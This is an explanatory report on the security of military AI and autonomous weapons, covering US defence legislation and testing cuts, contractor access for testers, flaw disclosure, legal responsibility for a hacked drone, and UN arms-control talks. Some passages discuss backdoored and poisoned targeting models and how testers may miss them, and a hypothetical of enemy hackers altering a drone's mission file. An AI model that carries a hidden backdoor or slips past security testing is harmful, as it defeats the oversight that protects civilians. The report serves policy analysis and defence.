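The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 added rules on AI security. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, these include physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys. The requirements are meant to cover poisoned data, tampering and model theft. GAO had earlier found weapons contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

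The act also requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The Pentagon must describe the weapon, give its reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. Some of this can go in a classified annex, so the public may never hear about a waiver that legislators have been told of.

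Congress had not agreed on the fiscal 2027 act by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. One section of the Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation that wants the weapons in service would then also test them, so an independent check would be more important.

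The House has no such provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the final act will support the command. The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. According to the memo, the defence secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

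### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to all of the ministry's AI, including targeting support software that isn't itself a weapon. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. British military projects must also produce safety cases, which suit security better than a checklist does, provided they take attackers into account. As in the United States, however, most of the people who judge the evidence work for the institution that wants the weapon.

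NATO can't approve or ban a member's weapons, but its 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI commit members to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life. The Pentagon's principle on reliability is almost identical. Allies have a practical reason to ask each other for evidence of this testing, because an intruder in one army's command software might get into another's.

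China and Russia have both sent papers to the United Nations that endorse human control over military AI. Neither appears to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that explains how it tests a weapon's security or who approves the results. They may have strict secret rules. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had unencrypted computers, which suggests that any such rules in Russia aren't applied to every cheap weapon.

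The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't fill the gap. If a company sold the same truck recognition model to a city for traffic monitoring, the act would apply to that use but not to the drone.

### The case for accepting more risk

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth describes military AI as a race, calls for an "AI-first" force, and argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI with imperfect alignment. He had made a similar argument about weapons in general two months earlier, in a National War College speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that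 troops don't have to fight without the equipment they need.

This reasoning holds when people would die because of a delay. Suppose a six-week security test holds back an interceptor that would save two people a week, so the delay leads to 12 deaths. The test would cut the chance of a fleet-wide compromise from 5% to 2%, and a compromise would kill 150 people. On average, the test would save 4.5 lives, so the army should field the interceptor first and test it afterwards. If a compromise would kill 1,000 people, the test would save 30 lives on average, and the army should test first. For a weapon that nobody needs yet, waiting does very little harm, so almost any useful test is worthwhile.

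But an army needs to know the chance of compromise to make this comparison, and tests are one of the main ways to find out. If it skips them to save time, it also loses the evidence it would need to judge whether skipping them was wise.

A Pentagon memo of 28 September on defences against drones shows the policy in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials must accept test results from other parts of government. This saves a lot of pointless work, but security test results go out of date even when the system stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. Approvals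 that rely on earlier cyber tests should therefore have an expiry date.

Critics of the faster approach can point to a GAO report of 14 October on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February.

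The sample is only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. Still, Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring compulsory for autonomous weapons, so three "don't know" answers out of ten are worrying if any of them concern such weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the June memorandum as demanding both speed and safeguards. That is a fair reading, but both depend on having enough people to run the tests.

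### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. He said it did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by September. Senator Jack Reed called the decision "reckless and damaging", according to Defense News. Former senior defence officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts might get weapons into service faster but feared the loss of independent oversight.

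The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Senator Warren's office (2026) uses the figures in the same way. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 173 as the number in May 2025, before the office removed 90 programmes, but GAO's figures imply that 173 remained after the removals.

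DOT&E removed some programmes from the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, so the drop of 92 doesn't mean that 92 weapons lost a check they needed. Directive 3000.09 also requires testing even for weapons that aren't on the list. Without DOT&E oversight, however, the service buying the weapon has more control over how hard the tests are and what happens to a bad result.

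The remaining staff have more to do, even with a shorter list of programmes. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 after the partial recovery, not counting military staff and contractors. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes or work outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

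The cuts affected cybersecurity less than most areas. By January 2026, the cyber assessment team had gone from 10 authorised positions to 9, while the land warfare team had gone from 19 to 5. But testing an AI-enabled weapon also requires expertise in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and spoofing, and staff reported gaps there.

Faster-track programmes get the least oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on them. Staff feared that the services might choose the faster track to avoid some of the tests that the law requires for major programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should add faster-track programmes to the office's legal mandate.

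GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of failure, but it did not identify a weapon that had failed in service because of them. Such a failure would not be expected this soon, because a weapon tested less thoroughly in 2025 may not face a capable attacker for years. Having fewer testers also makes it less likely that anyone would document a failure.

### What contractors should show to testers

A tester can check only what the supplier makes available. Each kind of access exposes different problems:

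| What the supplier opens | What testers can look for | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model's answers | Errors, and weakness against known tricks | A backdoor with an unusual trigger |
| The model's weights | Statistical signs of a backdoor | Backdoors that current methods can't detect |
| Training data and labelling records | Planted or mislabelled pictures | Changes to the weights after training |
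| Source code and company networks | Ways to alter the software or its updates | A dishonest employee with valid access |

Suppliers have reasons to resist giving testers their model weights and data, which may be worth more than the contract. Every copy is also another that a spy could steal, though testers could reduce this risk by working on the supplier's premises or on government computers with no outside connection. Access to company networks is more awkward because an authorised attack might disrupt work for other customers, but without it testers can't examine how software updates reach the weapon.

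The best time to settle access is before the government signs the contract, because afterwards the supplier can refuse or charge extra. In a separate report, GAO recommended involving testers when programmes first plan their purchases. The Pentagon agreed with 7 of that report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with 5 and rejected 1. One inspection before delivery isn't enough for AI. Lugo and Davis (2026) argue in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that AI's dependence on changing data and models is a reason to doubt that existing purchasing rules can keep up.

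Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required AI services that write its proprietary software to let officials audit and monitor their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used. The rules aren't specific to weapons, but an army could reasonably ask at least as much of a company whose model chooses what to attack. If the company refuses, the army can't show that the chance of compromise is low, so it should buy something else or use the model for a less dangerous task.

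### When someone finds a flaw in a weapon already in use

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After any change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The directive contains no procedure for telling allies or the makers of shared components about a flaw. President Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks, but its public text never uses the term again. The planned classified annex may contain a procedure.

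In civilian software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes it. The Pentagon has accepted reports from outside researchers about its public websites since 2016. Few outsiders can lawfully examine a weapon, so its flaws are more likely to be found by official testers, contractors or an enemy who has recovered the wreckage and won't report them.

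Publishing a flaw before every weapon has been repaired would help attackers, so an army has good reason to keep the details secret at first. It still has to tell every unit that uses the same software, including those of allies who bought the weapon. Until the repair is ready, commanders can ground the weapon or restrict its use. For example, they might let the example drone fly only with a working link and strike only with an operator's permission. This would prevent some missions, but fewer than grounding the whole fleet would.

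The choice is harder when the flaw is in a commercial part, such as the minicomputers in the Russian drones. Telling the manufacturer would protect hospitals and factories that use the part, but it would also let the enemy repair its own weapons. The American government has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret for its own operations. Secrecy loses value over time because the enemy may find the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 1% each week, it is about 23% over six months. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 5%, the six-month chance is about 74%, which strengthens the case for telling the manufacturer early.

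None of this helps if nobody repairs the flaws. Pentagon testers broke into one weapon through flaws they had already reported. Hegseth's memo on defences against drones gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate delays. The Pentagon could apply the same rule to unrepaired flaws.

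## International law and diplomacy

Suppose states A and B are at war, and both border neutral state C. A launches a drone like the one in the earlier examples to look for B's radar trucks. B's military hackers have moved the drone's permitted box into C and changed its target class to "lorry". The drone attacks a lorry beside a market in C and kills five civilians. The wreckage points to A, which built and launched the drone.

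No international court appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers must reason from general rules. The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act. International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, and many of its rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined it, but many of its rules on protecting civilians still apply to them as customary law, which is unwritten but which states accept as binding.

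### The hackers and their state

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, and B's hackers only edited a file. However, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by experts under the law professor Michael Schmitt, treats a cyber operation as an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage objects. By that test, B attacked the market and so broke the rule against attacking civilians. Because C is neutral, B probably also broke the United Nations Charter's ban on using force against another state, and it owes C reparation.

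Whether the hackers committed a war crime depends on what they intended. They may have wanted only to divert the drone and assumed that the new box covered empty farmland. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires that a person meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Hackers who knowingly risked civilians' lives might be guilty under the first standard but not the second.

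C also has to show that the hackers acted for B. If they were B's soldiers, their acts count as B's. If they were a criminal gang that B paid, courts have disagreed about how much control B must have had. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group. UN talks on cybersecurity haven't settled such questions. According to ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that follows the talks, the latest UN report reaffirms that international law applies to cyberspace but postpones the question of how it applies.

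### When B deceives the drone without breaking in

The case is harder to judge if B misleads A's drone without hacking A's computers. B's soldiers might put a printed pattern on a bus so that the drone's model identifies it as a radar truck, or they might transmit false navigation signals. Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. The side that launches a weapon normally has the attacker's duties, such as checking that the target is military.

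Jonathan Kwik, in *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), proposes that responsibility should pass to the party using such a countermeasure when the harm is foreseeable. If B hides its own trucks under patterned nets and A's drone then hits a bus by mistake, A would normally remain the attacker. If B puts the pattern on the bus, B has in effect chosen the victims. False navigation signals fall in between. B may not know where the first drone will come down, but if ten have already fallen on the same town, B can expect the next one to fall there too.

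Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that people remain responsible for an autonomous weapon because they decide how to program it and when to use it. This argument can support a stricter view of A's position if A knows that B uses decoys and still decides to launch.

Under Kwik's test, the easier a drone is to fool, the more foreseeable the harm from any countermeasure, so A might escape some of the blame by building a worse drone. One way to avoid this problem is to hold both states responsible for separate failures. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that don't count as attacks. B could break that rule by using its pattern, while A could break its own duties by launching a drone that it knows the pattern can fool.

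### The owner, the commander and the manufacturer

No treaty rule explicitly requires A to secure its weapons against hackers. The closest rule is the duty to take feasible precautions in attack, which includes choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. If a second officer could have compared the box with the written order in five minutes, A will struggle to explain why nobody did. A has a much better defence if B exploited a flaw that no tester had found.

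A might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet an obligation, unless the state's own conduct caused the situation. A would normally have to prove the facts behind its plea, and without records of what it loaded onto the drone and when, it may be unable to show that the drone was hacked.

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can cause serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making states liable for these violations without proof of fault. This would help the families in C, who could hardly examine A's software to prove negligence, and would give A a strong reason to invest in security. But it's less clear that A should pay when B deliberately picked the victims, unless A could then recover the money from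 B. Schmitt sees less need than Crootof for new rules.

The commander's liability depends on what they knew at the time. A commander who approved the correct box and had no warning of an intrusion has probably broken no rule. If technicians had reported that intruders could alter mission files, the commander had to consider feasible checks before launching. If the first of fifty drones turns towards C, the duty to cancel an attack on a clearly non-military target applies to the other forty-nine. The separate doctrine of command responsibility adds little, because it covers crimes by a commander's subordinates, and B's hackers aren't under A's command.

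Humanitarian law places few duties directly on the manufacturer. An employee who knowingly helped B could be guilty as an accomplice, but national courts would have to deal with carelessness. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that lawsuits against manufacturers would face major obstacles, including legal immunity. In the United States, for example, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (Supreme Court, 1988) protects a contractor from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A company could therefore lose this protection by hiding a known security flaw, but might keep it if it never looked for flaws.

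### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A's lawyers should have done this before the drone entered service. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom know what the lawyers considered.

Lawyers can disagree about whether a weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I should cover foreseeable hacking. The states that negotiated the article recorded that a review concerns a weapon's normal or expected use and need not cover every possible misuse. On a narrow reading, hacking is enemy misuse and outside the review, while on a broader one, interference is part of a weapon's normal environment in war. A drone that regularly loses its position under ordinary spoofing can't reliably be aimed at a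 military target, and the law prohibits weapons that by their nature can't be. The broader reading is more convincing for known, common methods of interference than for undiscovered flaws.

Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders (2023) argue that reviews of autonomous weapons need to go further than traditional weapons reviews, because these weapons perform functions that the law regulates. Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems too, including software that only proposes targets.

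In practice, the lawyers may never see the security evidence. *Chair's summary* (in den Bosch, 2024) records that some delegations at UN talks in August 2024 distinguished legal reviews, which Additional Protocol I makes mandatory, from technical reviews, which each state designs for itself. A red team's report would probably belong to a technical review. If A keeps the two reviews separate, a lawyer could approve the drone without knowing that testers had changed its mission file.

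Software updates raise the question of when a reviewed weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states in 2006 to review modified weapons too. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, would limit this to changes with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In September 2026, Mexico said it shared Belgium's concerns about the word "substantial", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The wording matters because A may update its drone every week. A retrained model would clearly qualify, but a routine patch might not, even though it can slightly change the model's scores.

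A's lawyers can't review a malicious update that nobody reported. To make it harder for such an update to bypass review, the army could sign only the file versions that the lawyers had reviewed, so that the drone would reject any others.

### What became of guiding principle (f)

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, its parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider physical security, the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons, and safeguards "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Because the principle only calls for consideration, a government could comply without adopting any safeguards against hacking.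 *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a Leiden University master's thesis (van de Pol, 2021), gives the principle's full wording and notes that the principles are non-binding.

The explicit reference to hacking then disappeared from the main negotiating drafts. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), called for rigorous testing, legal reviews and measures against bias, but didn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. (Article 36 is a campaign group named after the treaty provision.) The December 2025 draft didn't mention them either.

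Some general rules in the December draft would still help in A's case. It would prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also asked states to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, to provide a way to deactivate the weapon, and to test it in realistic simulations. A realistic simulation of war would include an enemy who interferes. But another paragraph shows that the drafters were thinking of changes made by the weapon itself. It told states to ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission "without human intervention". B's hackers are human, so the paragraph doesn't address what they did.

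Early in 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Such requirements could help against hacking, since a traceable system keeps evidence of who changed what. By September, Mexico had welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability to the latest draft. On 3 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed the main changes in a revised version and mentioned no addition on hacking, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). His list is weaker evidence than the final wording, but he would probably have mentioned a new paragraph on cybersecurity.

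The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter for future negotiations. Armenia regretted that the text didn't address the transfer of these weapons and their possible diversion to others. Manufacture and transfer both matter for security, because a weapon built with security flaws still has them when another army buys it.

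The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria later said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The chair clarified that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A drone with a dormant autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its owner never planned to use that mode. This is sensible, because a hacker might switch it on.

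### The November 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty had grown during the year. Over 40 states backed negotiations based on the draft text at the start of the group's March session, and over 70 did by the end of the week, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

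The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The compromise goes further than another round of general discussion because the experts must produce an instrument. They could restore the reference to hacking in it but are not required to, and A and B have no new legal duties in the meantime.

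### Declarations and resolutions

Outside the convention, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that support it agree that they should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is closer to a security standard than principle (f), because it covers testing security as well as considering it. But it isn't legally binding and sets no procedure for checking whether governments have done the tests.

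The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not, so even voluntary principles, which are easier to agree on than a treaty, have lost some important supporters.

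The UN General Assembly can't bind states on this subject, but no single state can block its resolutions. Resolution 78/241, adopted in 2023, led to a report by the Secretary-General that summarised governments' views, which WFUNA (2025) reproduces. Resolution 79/62 led to consultations in New York in 2025. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states in the assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These states could eventually negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join it.

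### A ban, a standard or national practice

Supporters of prohibition can use hacking as an argument. If testers can't rule out a backdoor, and one flaw can affect every copy of a weapon, no commander can be sure of limiting what the weapon will do. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Its paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026) also recommended that the rest target only objects that are military by nature. These limits would make some hacks harder. If a model has never learnt to recognise people, a hacker can't direct it at them by editing one line of the target profile, and would have to install a different model.

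However, B could also hijack a remotely piloted drone or alter a target list that people approve, and a ban on autonomous weapons would cover neither. The risk of hacking is therefore a stronger argument against weapons that nobody can recall or confine than against autonomy itself.

Others would allow the weapons but make security compulsory. Van de Pol argues that regulation would reduce the temptation to field weapons quickly without proper cybersecurity, and recommends common definitions, transparency and ways to ensure compliance. The convention's amended protocol on mines offers a precedent, requiring that no more than 10% of certain mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and that no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Engineers can check those figures by testing a sample, but they can't measure resistance to hacking this way because attackers learn and adapt. A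 binding standard would work better if it required particular practices, such as signed software, regular red-team tests, secure logs and a limit on the weapon's range that its main computer can't override.

The third position leaves security to each state. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and says states should choose their own forms of human control. The best argument for this view is that governments know their own weapons, attack methods change faster than treaties, and a detailed public standard could show an enemy which defences to expect. An army also has its own reasons to prevent hijacking, since a hijacker might turn the weapon on its troops. But that interest protects foreigners less well. If most hijacked drones would come down in C, A would suffer only part of the harm from its poor security. Leaving security to each state also gives C no way to find out whether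 A has taken any precautions, which is a good reason for at least some binding duties.

### Proving security without giving it away

Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's security depends on files that its owner can replace in seconds. To judge that security, inspectors would need the source code, the model and the results of attacks on both. Anyone with a copy of the model can design patterns that deceive it, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be even more useful to an enemy. A state could let inspectors test a single drone in a closed laboratory, but it might give them a better-protected one than it uses in war. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, and other weapon producers would probably insist on the same.

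A limited form of verification might still work. Before each flight, A could deposit a hash of the drone's files with a neutral body. After the strike on the market, A could show investigators the original files, and they could confirm that the files matched the hash. If the memory recovered from the wreckage contained a different box, that would be evidence that somebody had altered the file after the deposit.

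A would have to add a long random number to the files before calculating the hash. Otherwise B might work out the box by trial and error. If B knew the rest of the file, and knew that one corner lay within an area 100 kilometres square and was rounded to the nearest 100 metres, it would have only about a million positions to try. Even with the random number, B couldn't tell from the hash whether the files were secure or correct to begin with.

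For nuclear disarmament, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Their method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A similar proof might one day show that a drone's program keeps it inside a set area, but not that the drone's model recognises only radar trucks.

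### Hotlines and restraint

Confidence-building measures need less proof. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet deal on incidents at sea. It could include a hotline. If A notices that its drone has turned towards C when it is 27 kilometres from the border and flying at 30 metres per second, a call would give C 15 minutes to clear the market or shoot the drone down. The call would also make A's later explanation more believable.

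A weapons hotline could build on the UN's directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which includes more than 115 states, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). But an office that answers questions about malware may be unable to reach the air defence commander, so the hotline would need military staff on duty at all hours. It would also need authentication, or B could send a false reassurance. The greatest limitation is that A has to notice the hijacking, which is unlikely if the drone has no command link. A hotline is cheap and could save lives, but it would do more to reduce confusion after a strike than to prevent one.

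Limits on hacking are harder to agree on. Under the UN's 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, states should not attack critical infrastructure or put hidden functions into IT products, but Red Hot Cyber points out that ignoring the norms has no legal consequences. A promise never to hack weapons would be unrealistic and might lead to more deaths, because disabling an enemy drone is lawful and often protects people. States could more plausibly promise not to hack nuclear warning systems, no-strike lists or the functions that abort an attack. An army gains little from corrupting an enemy's no-strike list unless it wants the enemy to hit protected places.

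Even this narrower promise would be difficult to verify. The same access may let an intruder disable a drone, redirect it or read its orders, so a victim who finds the intruder can't tell which was planned. States might keep the promise anyway if they feared retaliation in kind. The UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity could take up the idea when its thematic groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. The forum's talks are separate from those on autonomous weapons, so hacked weapons could easily remain a side issue in both.
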